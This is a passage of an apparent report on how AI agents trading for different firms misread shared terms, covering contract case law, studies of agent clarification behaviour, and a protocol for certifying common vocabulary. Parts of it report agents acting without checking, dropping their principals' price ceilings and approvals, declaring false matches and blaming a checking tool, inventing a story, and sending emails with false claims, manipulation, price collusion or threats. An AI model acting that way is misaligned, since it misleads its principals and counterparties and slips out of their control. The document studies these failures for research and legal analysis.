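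In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine, the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract.

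Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected this defense. They found no mistake about a term, because both programs had worked as designed and arrived at the price that the contracts stated. The customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would function properly. This was a mistake about price and market conditions rather than a meaning mismatch, since everyone agreed on what "10 bitcoin for 1 ether" meant.

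The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had been of the right kind. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades at the time. But the software was deterministic (it always produced the same output from the same input), so the judges considered the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting by mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They included anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so that a firm can't discover a mistake and profit by leaving its program running.

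Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and that he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The majority saw no reason to disagree.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the customers had not mistaken a term but thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen himself had blamed a breakdown the next morning, in an e-mail to Quoine with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades because this would not have harmed any third party.

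Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but the majority's gives traders more certainty. If a court can reverse any trade that looks absurd the next day, a trader can't safely resell what it bought overnight. Mance partly answered this objection by relying on a power that judges can decline to use when an innocent third party has already bought the goods.

The approved-vendor mismatch would meet the requirement that Quoine failed to meet, because the buyer and supplier differ over the terms themselves. Under the majority's reasoning about timing, a supplier that learns the buyer's meaning before it accepts the next order couldn't rely on what its programmer believed a year earlier. Mance gave an example closer to a mismatch, in which one party writes a price per "pound" but means per "piece". A counterparty who knows the market would notice that the word was wrong. Knowing the market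 wouldn't expose a mismatch over "limit", because firms commonly set both yearly and per-order limits.

### Whose act is it when an agent responds?

A court has to decide who sent a message before it can decide what the message meant. US statutes have covered this question for software since about 2000. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if nobody at either firm knew about it. Under UETA, a record binds a person if it results from that person's act or the act of a program the person uses. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes such contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

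UETA's rule for errors mainly protects individuals. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a firm's program can avoid the effects of the mistake if the program offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and if the person acts promptly and keeps no benefit. When two programs deal with each other, UETA generally leaves mistakes to the parties' contract and ordinary law.

In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a template statute for such contracts, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers both deterministic systems and those whose output varies. Under Article 7, a system's action is attributed by the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so a supplier would answer for its sales agent even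 if another company had trained the language model. A party can't disown an action merely because the result was unexpected.

Article 8 makes an exception. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a party may not rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the relying party knew that or should have known. This might have helped Quoine, whose customers had no reason to expect purchases at 250 times the market price. But the article doesn't specify when the relying party must have known, and B2C2 found out only the next morning.

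The exception does little to resolve a meaning mismatch. In the approved-vendor example, each agent did what its own principal expected. Each firm would have been surprised only by how the other understood the message, and the model law leaves such misunderstandings to ordinary contract law.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL keeps a public table of enactments, which a firm should check before relying on Article 8. Two international bodies have taken preparatory steps. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) is a template statute, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that it is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one that contains Article 8. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*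 that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the model law or to issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms, and that an outside study was due in 2026.

### "Reason to know" when nobody programmed the reading

The Quoine majority could examine the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's software did exactly what he had programmed it to do. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence with "a mind of its own". No engineer decides how a language model will interpret "limit" in a particular message. One company trains the model, another supplies its instructions and documents, and the model may interpret the same message differently from one run to the next.

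Sometimes a court can avoid the problem because the interpretation that decides the dispute is written in ordinary code. In the approved-vendor example, somebody wrote the line that compares 50,000 with a single order, and a court could ask what that person knew. UNCITRAL's guide notes that one automated system can combine deterministic parts with parts whose output varies.

Even if the model's reading is decisive, a court could still look for a responsible human. Commentators on the Quoine trial objected that a past programmer can't know of a future mistake, and language models make it harder to find a person who knew. The model's developer has probably never heard of the buyer, and the supplier's staff may never have seen the message. A court that looked only at people would often find that nobody knew of the mismatch, so many mismatches would leave no contract, as in the Peerless case.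 The court could still hold a firm responsible if its staff had seen the agent misread limits before and kept using it.

Another approach borrows from the law on human agents, which generally treats what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer. On this approach, if the buyer's agent sends a document that defines "limit" and the supplier's agent processes it, the supplier has received the definition. The role of the buyer's contact in the chicken case also suggests that if the supplier's agent asks whether the limit applies per order and the buyer's agent says yes, the buyer will struggle to disown the answer. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law more broadly to analyze the problems of delegating work to AI.

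The comparison between a language model and an employee has limits, because a court can question an employee about what they understood, while a model's later explanation of its output may not describe how it produced that output. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in its model law so as not to imply that automated systems have a will of their own.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should apply objective standards to AI instead of searching for its intentions. Contract law can readily do this because "reason to know" is already an objective standard. A court can establish from the logs what information the supplier's agent had, then ask what a competent person would have inferred from it. This is close to Mance's test, and it is probably the most workable approach to a misread term because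 courts don't need a theory of what a model knows.

The court would still have to decide how competent that person should be. Suppose the buyer's definition of "limit" is on page 212 of a supplier manual. A salesperson might reasonably miss it, but an agent can process the whole manual in seconds, so a judge might expect more of a firm that uses one. The chicken seller benefited from being new to poultry, but a newcomer whose language model has learned from decades of trade publications may find it harder to claim that it didn't know the trade's customs.

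Firms can settle some of these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for automated contracts between businesses, written for the European Law Institute but not yet approved by it. Firms could use such terms to specify which documents count as notice of a definition, just as trading partner agreements specify when an electronic message takes effect.

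### The approved vendor in court

Suppose the manufacturer refuses to pay the three invoices, which total 172,800, and the supplier sues under US law. What the manufacturer owes depends on whose meanings the court adopts.

| Finding | What the buyer owes |
|---|---|
| The supplier's meanings of "approved" and "limit" count | 172,800 |
| The buyer placed orders, but its meaning of "limit" counts | At most 50,000 under the contract |
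| There was no contract, and the buyer can return the parts | The parts |
| There was no contract, and the buyer has used the parts | Their reasonable value |

The last outcome may be little better for the buyer than losing. If 48,000 was a fair price for each batch, the reasonable value of the parts is about 144,000 before tax. A buyer might also have to pay for any parts it kept beyond its limit, even if the court accepted its meaning of "limit".

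On the facts so far, neither firm had reason to know what the other meant by "limit", which puts the dispute in the first row of the Restatement table. If the buyer had sent a manual defining the limit as a yearly total, the supplier would have had reason to know the buyer's meaning, and that meaning would count. If the supplier had sent terms describing a cap per order, the supplier's meaning would count. If both had sent their documents and neither had acted on the other's, each would have had reason to know the other's meaning, and neither meaning would count. This last situation may become common, because agents can exchange hundreds of pages before a first order at almost no cost.

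A dispute over the word "approved" would depend more on how the buyer phrased its requests. "Please supply 400 valves" reads as an order, whatever the buyer's internal procedure for approved vendors, but "What would 400 valves cost?" does not. A mandate would be useful evidence because it would record whether the buyer had authorized any purchase.

The buyer's conduct after the first delivery would also matter. If its staff saw the delivery and the invoice, said nothing and let their agent request two more batches, the supplier could argue that the buyer had accepted the supplier's meaning. The argument is weaker if only software handled the paperwork, because a court would first have to decide whether the buyer knew about a delivery that no person had noticed.

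The buyer never dealt with the reseller that shipped the third batch, so the reseller would have to show that the buyer had agreed to buy from it, or find another basis for claiming the value of the parts. Its simplest course may be to seek payment from the supplier.

The burden of proof depends on who has the money. If the buyer has not paid, the supplier must prove its meanings of "approved" and "limit". If the buyer's agent has already paid all three invoices, the buyer must sue to recover the money and prove its own meanings. The evidence here is evenly balanced, so whoever has to sue may well lose. The buyer therefore has good reason to make its agent hold any invoice that doesn't match a purchase order.

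## Experiments with language-model agents given ambiguous terms

Courts deal with a misunderstanding only after it has cost somebody money. Language models might prevent many such disputes because, unlike EDI software, they have learned the ordinary and trade meanings of most words, can apply a definition written in plain English, and can ask for clarification when a message is unclear.

### The case for relying on the model

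On this view, earlier mismatches happened mostly because software was rigid. An order system from the 1990s couldn't read a partner's implementation guide, so a programmer had to read it and write new code. A language model can read the guide before the first order and follow it immediately. If the guide doesn't define "limit", the supplier's agent can ask whether the figure covers one order or a year. Asking would take far less work than matching two ontologies or persuading an industry to adopt a standard.

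The best current models are very good at following definitions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 items, each containing a new meaning for a familiar word and a question that depends on it. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

Models can also flag unfamiliar terms. In an example from *X-SYNTH* (2026), a salesperson received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". "FZ" was the company's term for filing a new sales opportunity. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged both "FZ" and "PO" as unknown in its reasoning, but its output reported only that there was nothing to file, so the salesperson would not have learned that the terms were unknown to the model.

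Language models' knowledge of trade usage is less dependable than it looks. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found problems with models' understanding of even the field's standard vocabulary, and recommends defining important terms in the prompt. A firm's private rules are harder still for models because they are not in the training data. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) gives the example of a "qualified opportunity", which each company defines by its own criteria.

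### Familiar words with private meanings

Wu and Xiao tested how models answer when they don't see a term's private definition. In one example, a real distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, but nothing in that clause suggests that the word has a narrow meaning. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

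To compare different kinds of words, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The table shows how often two models answered wrongly when they weren't given the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
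| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words caused more errors than invented ones, which helps explain why "limit" is more dangerous than "FZ". A short explanation based on the source cut GPT-6 Astra's error rate across all three kinds from 18.2% to 1.8%. The explanation had to come from the source. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own explanation of each term, it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

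These errors were hard to detect from the models' answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on the first attempt, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. For familiar words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. A firm therefore can't rely on an agent that looks up definitions only when its stated confidence is low.

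Asking a second model may not help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also answered incorrectly on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% that Wu and Xiao would expect if the errors were unrelated. Two firms' agents could therefore share a default reading of "vendor" and confirm it to each other, while one firm's payment system follows a different rule. Neither firm would learn about that rule from the agents' agreement.

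Real contracts were harder than the invented vocabularies. On 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, adding the relevant definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to exhibits or other clauses that the model didn't see, which may explain some of the errors. Others may come from flawed questions, since models wrote most of the questions and their answers. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the sources, they agreed that the sources supported the answer for only 13. The exact error rates for contracts are therefore less reliable than the pattern in the table.

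An agent may also fail to find a definition that its firm has on file. Companies often give a model only the passages that a search program picks out as relevant. In Wu and Xiao's searches of the contracts, those passages included the necessary definition 29% to 44% of the time.

### Is ordinary language a poor medium for agents?

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trace misunderstandings between agents to the use of human language itself. A language model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, and many different internal states can lead to the same sentence. The agent receiving a sentence can therefore only estimate the sender's internal state. Zhou and colleagues argue that the errors in these estimates build up over a conversation until the agents' plans diverge, and they suggest training models from the start to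 exchange more structured information.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages, and then both bought at the same time. If together they bought more than the supply of any resource, both got nothing. The table shows their joint reward as a share of the best possible.

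| Conflict between the agents' projects | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talking helped the agents a great deal. Pairing different models did not always hurt, even though their internal representations presumably differ more than those of two copies of one model. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8%, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

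The results are still consistent with a weaker version of Zhou and colleagues' argument. Each model could find the best plan on its own when it had all the information, but pairs under strong conflict found it in only 33% of rounds. Agents sometimes lost track of what they had agreed or what an earlier phrase referred to. A structured format might have worked better, but Yao and colleagues didn't test another medium.

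Neither result is very relevant to the approved vendor. Even if the buyer's agent could copy its entire internal state to the supplier's agent, the supplier's order system would still compare 50,000 with each order. A medium that people can't read would also leave a court with much less evidence of what the parties agreed.

### Noticing, asking and guessing

The remaining argument for language models is that they can ask what an ambiguous term means. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) use the term "interpretation-level misalignment" for when an agent picks one of several plausible readings and acts on it without checking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The user may want to pay it, decline it or just hear about it, but the agent pays it.

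GPT-5 was tested on cases that lacked necessary information. In 148 of the 182 cases retained (81%), it took an action that the user's request didn't justify. This rate is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 makes this mistake in ordinary use, because the cases came from a group designed to provoke it.

She and colleagues also built a guardrail that checks actions before the agent carries them out. In its last step, a model that hasn't seen the proposed action works out which actions the request and context support. If there is more than one, the guardrail blocks the agent. Across 11 models, it missed 2.1% of the unjustified runs on these cases, compared with 44.3% when a model judged only whether the action was appropriate. However, it would probably have let the supplier's agent book the orders, because nothing in that agent's context suggested a second reading of "limit".

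Older models rarely asked for clarification even when they could recognize ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions such as "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because *Annie* has been filmed several times. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When they just had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving them relevant documents made them ask even less often. That is a bad sign for trade, where an agent usually has plenty of documents but the one it needs may belong to the other firm.

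A newer model, GPT-5.4, asked for clarification somewhat more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave it search tools and research questions with technical terms replaced by generic words, such as "a fungus" for a particular species. It asked in none of the runs on one set of questions and in 9.5% on each of the other two. In 48% to 82% of runs, it showed no sign of noticing the problem. When it noticed but didn't ask, it stated an assumption and carried on. Its answers cited their sources about as accurately as before, so a reader could easily trust an answer that was well supported but addressed the wrong question.

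Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the answers in that study. It could be more useful between firms, because the counterparty can object. If told "We will treat 50,000 as a cap on each order," the buyer's agent could have corrected the assumption.

Agents seem to ask for clarification mainly when they can't proceed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a Claude Opus agent told to "clear" three items. It cleared a usage history without checking whether the user wanted it deleted, then asked about the other two only because it couldn't find them. *ClarEval* (2026) found that the most common failure of coding agents in single exchanges was to assume a likely meaning for a phrase like "clean up" and write the code.

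The largest of these experiments, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five models in four agent programs on 48 computer tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. Each task's goal, context or constraints were made vague or left out. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints, such as which files the agent could use, lowered it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points. This matters for a term like "limit", which sets a constraint.

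Huang and colleagues scored agents against the original constraints even when the agents had never received them. The 73 points therefore measure the effect of a missing rule, not the agents' carelessness. A supplier's agent that doesn't have the buyer's definition of "limit" is in the same position. It can finish the job without the rule, so it has little reason to stop. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would mostly have helped them complete unfinished work, and that most of the violations would have remained.

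Developers can train agents to ask for clarification more often. Prompting alone was not enough in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), where models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. People are an imperfect standard of comparison, because human participants in the dialogues analysed in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) rarely asked about ambiguous wording and preferred to act on a guess, while language models sometimes did ask.

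Training agents on vague instructions may not help them catch mismatches in meaning, because a message such as "Your limit is 50,000" looks complete even when the two agents assume different periods. To catch this mismatch, an agent would need a rule such as "always confirm the period of a limit", which somebody has to think of beforehand.

### Agents with separate principals

Most of these experiments involve one agent and one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that act for different principals and can't see each other's files. It covers more than 2,500 recorded runs in areas such as legal work, purchasing and contract negotiation, with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

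The experiments showed no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a document, the others accepted this and stopped trying to access it. Agents also changed their principals' instructions when they passed work on, for example by dropping a price ceiling or a required approval.

At the end of a negotiation, the two sides sometimes filed different terms, even when the correct fact had appeared in their messages. The more successful agents compared their terms line by line before filing. This takes little effort and guards against clerical differences, but it would not have caught the mismatch in the approved-vendor example, because both firms would have filed "50,000". To find it, the agents would have had to compare what they would do with a second order.

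Even an explicit comparison doesn't help if the agents dismiss its result. In *PARLEY* (2026), pairs of agents solved puzzles in which each had different information. In one run, a checking tool reported that their grids still differed in one place, but both agents declared a perfect match and blamed the tool.

Agents can nonetheless complete simple trades in ordinary language. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. The employees rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

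In the mistakes Anthropic described, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another invented a story about moving house. These were not mismatches in meaning between the two sides. Employees with the weaker of two models got worse prices in parallel simulated markets but didn't notice, so their satisfaction is not strong evidence that the agents did well. The setting also left little room for private definitions, because a one-time sale of a bag of ping-pong balls between colleagues in the same office involves no annual limit or list of approved resellers.

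### What the 12.6% of misaligned emails were

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a much longer trading relationship. In its simulation, several agents each ran a vending-machine business for a year and competed for the same customers. They could email each other and transfer money or stock. Across 20 runs with 13 models, the researchers classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned. Models from two other companies, following the same procedure, classed 11.5% and 10.4% as misaligned.

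An email counted as misaligned if it contained any of the following:

- a factual claim that the simulator's records or the email itself contradicted
- manipulation, such as false urgency or unfair terms presented as generous
- a proposal or signal to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers
- a threat to harm the other business

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. The classification depended on what an email said, whether or not the sender later acted on it.

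This differs from a mismatch because the statement was false by a standard all the agents shared. They all used the same banking and inventory tools, so an agent's claim to have paid was false if its bank ledger showed no payment. In a mismatch, the sender's statement is true by its own firm's definition. For example, one company may mark an invoice "paid" when it approves the transfer, while its supplier counts it as paid only when the money arrives.

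The two cases look the same to the supplier at first, because in both it has an email about a payment but no money. A bank statement would show that the money hadn't arrived but not why. To find out why, the supplier would have to ask what the buyer's system does when it marks an invoice paid.

Many of the false claims could have been mistakes rather than lies. Li and colleagues had a model search the agents' reasoning for signs of intent. It confirmed intent in 33 of the 218 misaligned emails for which reasoning was available, but in none of the 131 that made false claims. The reasoning was available only as a summary, so some deception may have gone undetected. The bank ledger had the information needed to check all 137 false claims about payments, and in 73% of those cases the agent had read it within the previous simulated day.

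The odds that an agent would send back a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one. If agents react the same way to emails that only seem deceptive, a counterparty that mistakes an honest mismatch in meaning for deception could reply dishonestly, though nobody has tested this.

### How close the experiments come to trade between firms

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these experiments. Su and Cardie's results are the most dated, and current models may ask considerably more often than GPT-4.1 did. Wu and Xiao's result is more likely to hold as models improve, because a better model can't know a definition nobody has given it. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra made about half as many errors as DeepSeek V4 Flash on invented words and less than a third as many on words with their usual meaning. It was only modestly better on familiar words with a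 new meaning.

The table compares the studies that come closest to a mismatch between firms.

| Study | Models | Two or more agents trading or negotiating | Different private definitions | Real goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Xiao | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek Flash | No | Definitions shown or withheld | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3.5 Flash | Yes | No | No |
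| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 | In some scenarios | Private files, not definitions | No |
| Li and colleagues (vending) | 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these experiments isolates mismatches between firms in live trade. To do that, researchers would need both firms' messages, definitions and system records, which companies have little reason to share. Even with those records, a mismatch that never caused a dispute would be hard to find.

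In a controlled experiment, researchers could give a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent manuals that differ only in how they define "limit", let them trade for a simulated year, and count how often either agent asks about the term before the second order. They could then repeat the test with matching manuals to see how many unnecessary questions the agents ask. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) similarly compares how two agents apply a term to the same events before the agents rely on it.

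## Testing whether two agents use a term alike

Two firms can test whether their agents use a term alike by giving both agents the same cases and comparing the answers. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, which Philipp Schoenegger of Microsoft AI and three colleagues published in February 2026, gives a protocol for this with a statistical guarantee. Terms on which the agents rarely contradict each other join a certified core vocabulary, and the agents use only those terms when they have to reach the same decision.

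In their example, a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent uses "high-risk" for any case that raises a concern, but the execution agent flags only severe ones, real threats can go unflagged without either agent detecting the mismatch. The protocol compares only which cases each agent would flag, not their definitions or internal workings, so firms can use it without showing each other their ontologies or prompts.

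### From Quine's rabbit to a test for agents

The approach comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. A course text, NPTEL's *Module 8 : W.V.QUINE*, explains that Quine defined "stimulus meaning" as a pair consisting of everything that would prompt a speaker to assent and everything that would prompt dissent.

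Schoenegger and colleagues apply this to two agents and to events both can inspect, such as a transaction or an image. They also record neutral answers to distinguish them from unasked questions.

Dolan (1967), in a paper on machine translation, explains Quine's conclusion that two ways of translating a language can both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what countless sentences mean. In Quine's example, someone who uses "gavagai" for a rabbit and someone who uses it for the attached parts of a rabbit would always agree on when the word applies, because rabbits and their attached parts are always present together. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses Quine's argument to claim that an AI system's fluent English doesn't prove it means what people mean. On that view, mutual understanding requires a shared conceptual structure as well as matching use of words.

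This objection is serious for a theory of meaning but matters much less in trade. If the supplier's system would treat every possible order exactly as the buyer's would, the buyer loses nothing, even if the two systems rely on different concepts. The costly differences are those that would show up in some order the firms did not test.

### How a term passes

The protocol tests one term at a time:

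1. Choose a set of events and give each one a public identifier.
2. Ask both agents whether the term applies to each event. They answer yes, no or neutral, and a shared ledger records the answers.
3. Count the events on which at least one agent gave a definite answer (*n*), those on which both did (*k*), and those on which one answered yes and the other no (*c*).
4. Calculate an upper bound, *u*, on the true rate of contradiction.
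5. Certify the term if *u* is no higher than a chosen threshold and the coverage, *k*/*n*, reaches a chosen minimum.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier test "approved" on 70 events. Both agents are neutral on 4, exactly one is neutral on 6, and they give the same definite answer on the other 60. Then *n* is 66, *k* is 60, *c* is 0, and coverage is 91%.

The agents never contradicted each other in this sample, but they might do so on other events. The protocol allows for this with the Wilson score bound, a standard formula in which *p* is the observed rate *c*/*k* and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence:

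`u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)`

With 60 comparisons and no contradictions, *u* is 4.3%, so "approved" passes at a threshold of 5%. A single contradiction would raise *u* to 7.1%, and the term would fail.

Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation. After a failure, the ledger also shows which events the agents disagreed on, which may be more useful to the firms than the score. If the contradictions all involve resellers, for example, staff at both firms will know to discuss resellers.

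The coverage rule can let a term pass even when one agent is neutral on most events. The simulations in the paper set the minimum coverage at 10%. Suppose the buyer's agent gives a definite answer on 520 events, while the supplier's agent gives one only on the 52 easiest and agrees on all of them. Coverage is exactly 10% and the agents have not contradicted each other, so the term passes, although the supplier's agent was neutral on the other 468 events. An order system can't be neutral, because it either ships the goods or doesn't. Trading firms should therefore require much higher coverage, or count it as a disagreement when one agent is neutral and the other gives a definite answer.

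### How many comparisons a term needs

With no contradictions in *k* comparisons, the Wilson formula simplifies to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²). This falls to 5% when *k* reaches 51.4, so a term needs at least 52 comparisons. Each contradiction raises that minimum by about 30. The table also gives the minimums for an exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly.

| Contradictions | Comparisons needed, Wilson bound | Comparisons needed, exact test |
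|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 153 |

The columns differ because the Wilson bound is an approximation. If two agents would contradict each other on exactly 5% of events, the chance of no contradiction in 52 comparisons is 0.95^52, or about 7%. According to the paper's theorem, such a term will pass no more than 5% of the time, which requires 59 comparisons. The error is small and matters only near the threshold. If the agents would contradict each other on 10% of events, the term has only a 0.4% chance of passing 52 comparisons. Seven extra comparisons add almost no work for software, so firms may as well use the exact test.

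The 95% is how often the test rejects a bad term, not the share of certified terms that are good. A firm that runs the exact test on 20 terms, each with a true rate just over 5%, should expect about one to pass.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest disagreement thresholds of 2–5% where safety is critical and 10–20% for exploratory work. By the Wilson formula, a 2% threshold requires at least 133 comparisons per term, and a 10% threshold requires at least 25. Their guarantee applies to each term separately, so the risk of at least one disagreement grows with the number of terms in a deal, as it does in ontology matching.

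### What the simulations found

In the simulations, two agents applied six color words to 1,000 events. The first 400 were used to test the words and the other 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. The threshold was 5% and the confidence level was 95%. To imitate the variability of real models, the simulations made 5% of answers neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| How the agents differed | Disagreement using all six words | Disagreement using certified words | Words certified, on average |
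|---|---|---|---|
| Only by random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| In the meaning of some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly, on every word | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The last row shows the largest reduction, 96%, but the protocol certified no words in 95 of the 100 runs in that condition, so the 1.8% must come from the other five. In most runs, the agents learned that they had no vocabulary they could safely use, but did not communicate more reliably. That warning is valuable, though they would still need another way to make a deal.

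The two agents in the first row had identical policies, yet they lost 2.2 of their six words. Noise alone made them contradict each other on about 2% of events. That is well below the 5% threshold, but a short test can't reliably tell the two rates apart. A word with a true rate of 2% has a 35% chance of passing after 52 comparisons, about 58% after 118, and more than 97% after 500. When a term fails a short test, the firms should therefore test it on more events before concluding that they mean different things by it.

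### The test with language models

The researchers also tested the protocol on language models moderating online content. They made two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained each on 150 examples with different proportions of each label so that their policies would diverge. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". The test used 120 events and a threshold of 6%.

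Only two of the six terms passed. "Benign" had no contradictions, and "sensitive" had a contradiction rate of 2%. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6% when the agents used only those two terms, but they lost "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator could hardly work without.

The fall in disagreement is also uncertain, because the researchers measured it on only 50 held-out events. With two terms, that allows at most 100 comparisons, so a 2.6% disagreement rate means no more than two or three contradictions. If all 100 comparisons counted, the protocol's formula would give an upper bound of about 6.7% on the disagreement rate, higher than the 5.3% the agents started with. The experiment shows that the protocol can run on real language models, but it's weak evidence that certification halves their disagreements. It also doesn't show how the protocol would perform with the much stronger models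 that firms use in late 2026.

### When a meaning changes after the test

A certificate applies to the two agents as they were when tested. A firm may later update its model, rewrite its instructions or start selling in a new market, and any of these can change how its agent uses a term. So the protocol retests each certified term at intervals on new events and removes any term that no longer passes.

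Schoenegger and colleagues simulated 50 rounds and changed one agent's use of a term in round 10. Without retesting, disagreement on the certified vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought it back to about 2% by removing the changed term, and the average vocabulary fell from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

The average of 4.6% is still below the 5% threshold, so a firm that monitored only that figure would have missed the problem. If the changed term caused the whole increase and the agents used all their terms equally often, they contradicted each other on that term about 13% of the time. Firms therefore need to retest each term separately, preferably after every update as well as on fixed dates. Retesting 20 terms on 59 events each takes 1,180 comparisons, which two agents can do quickly and cheaply.

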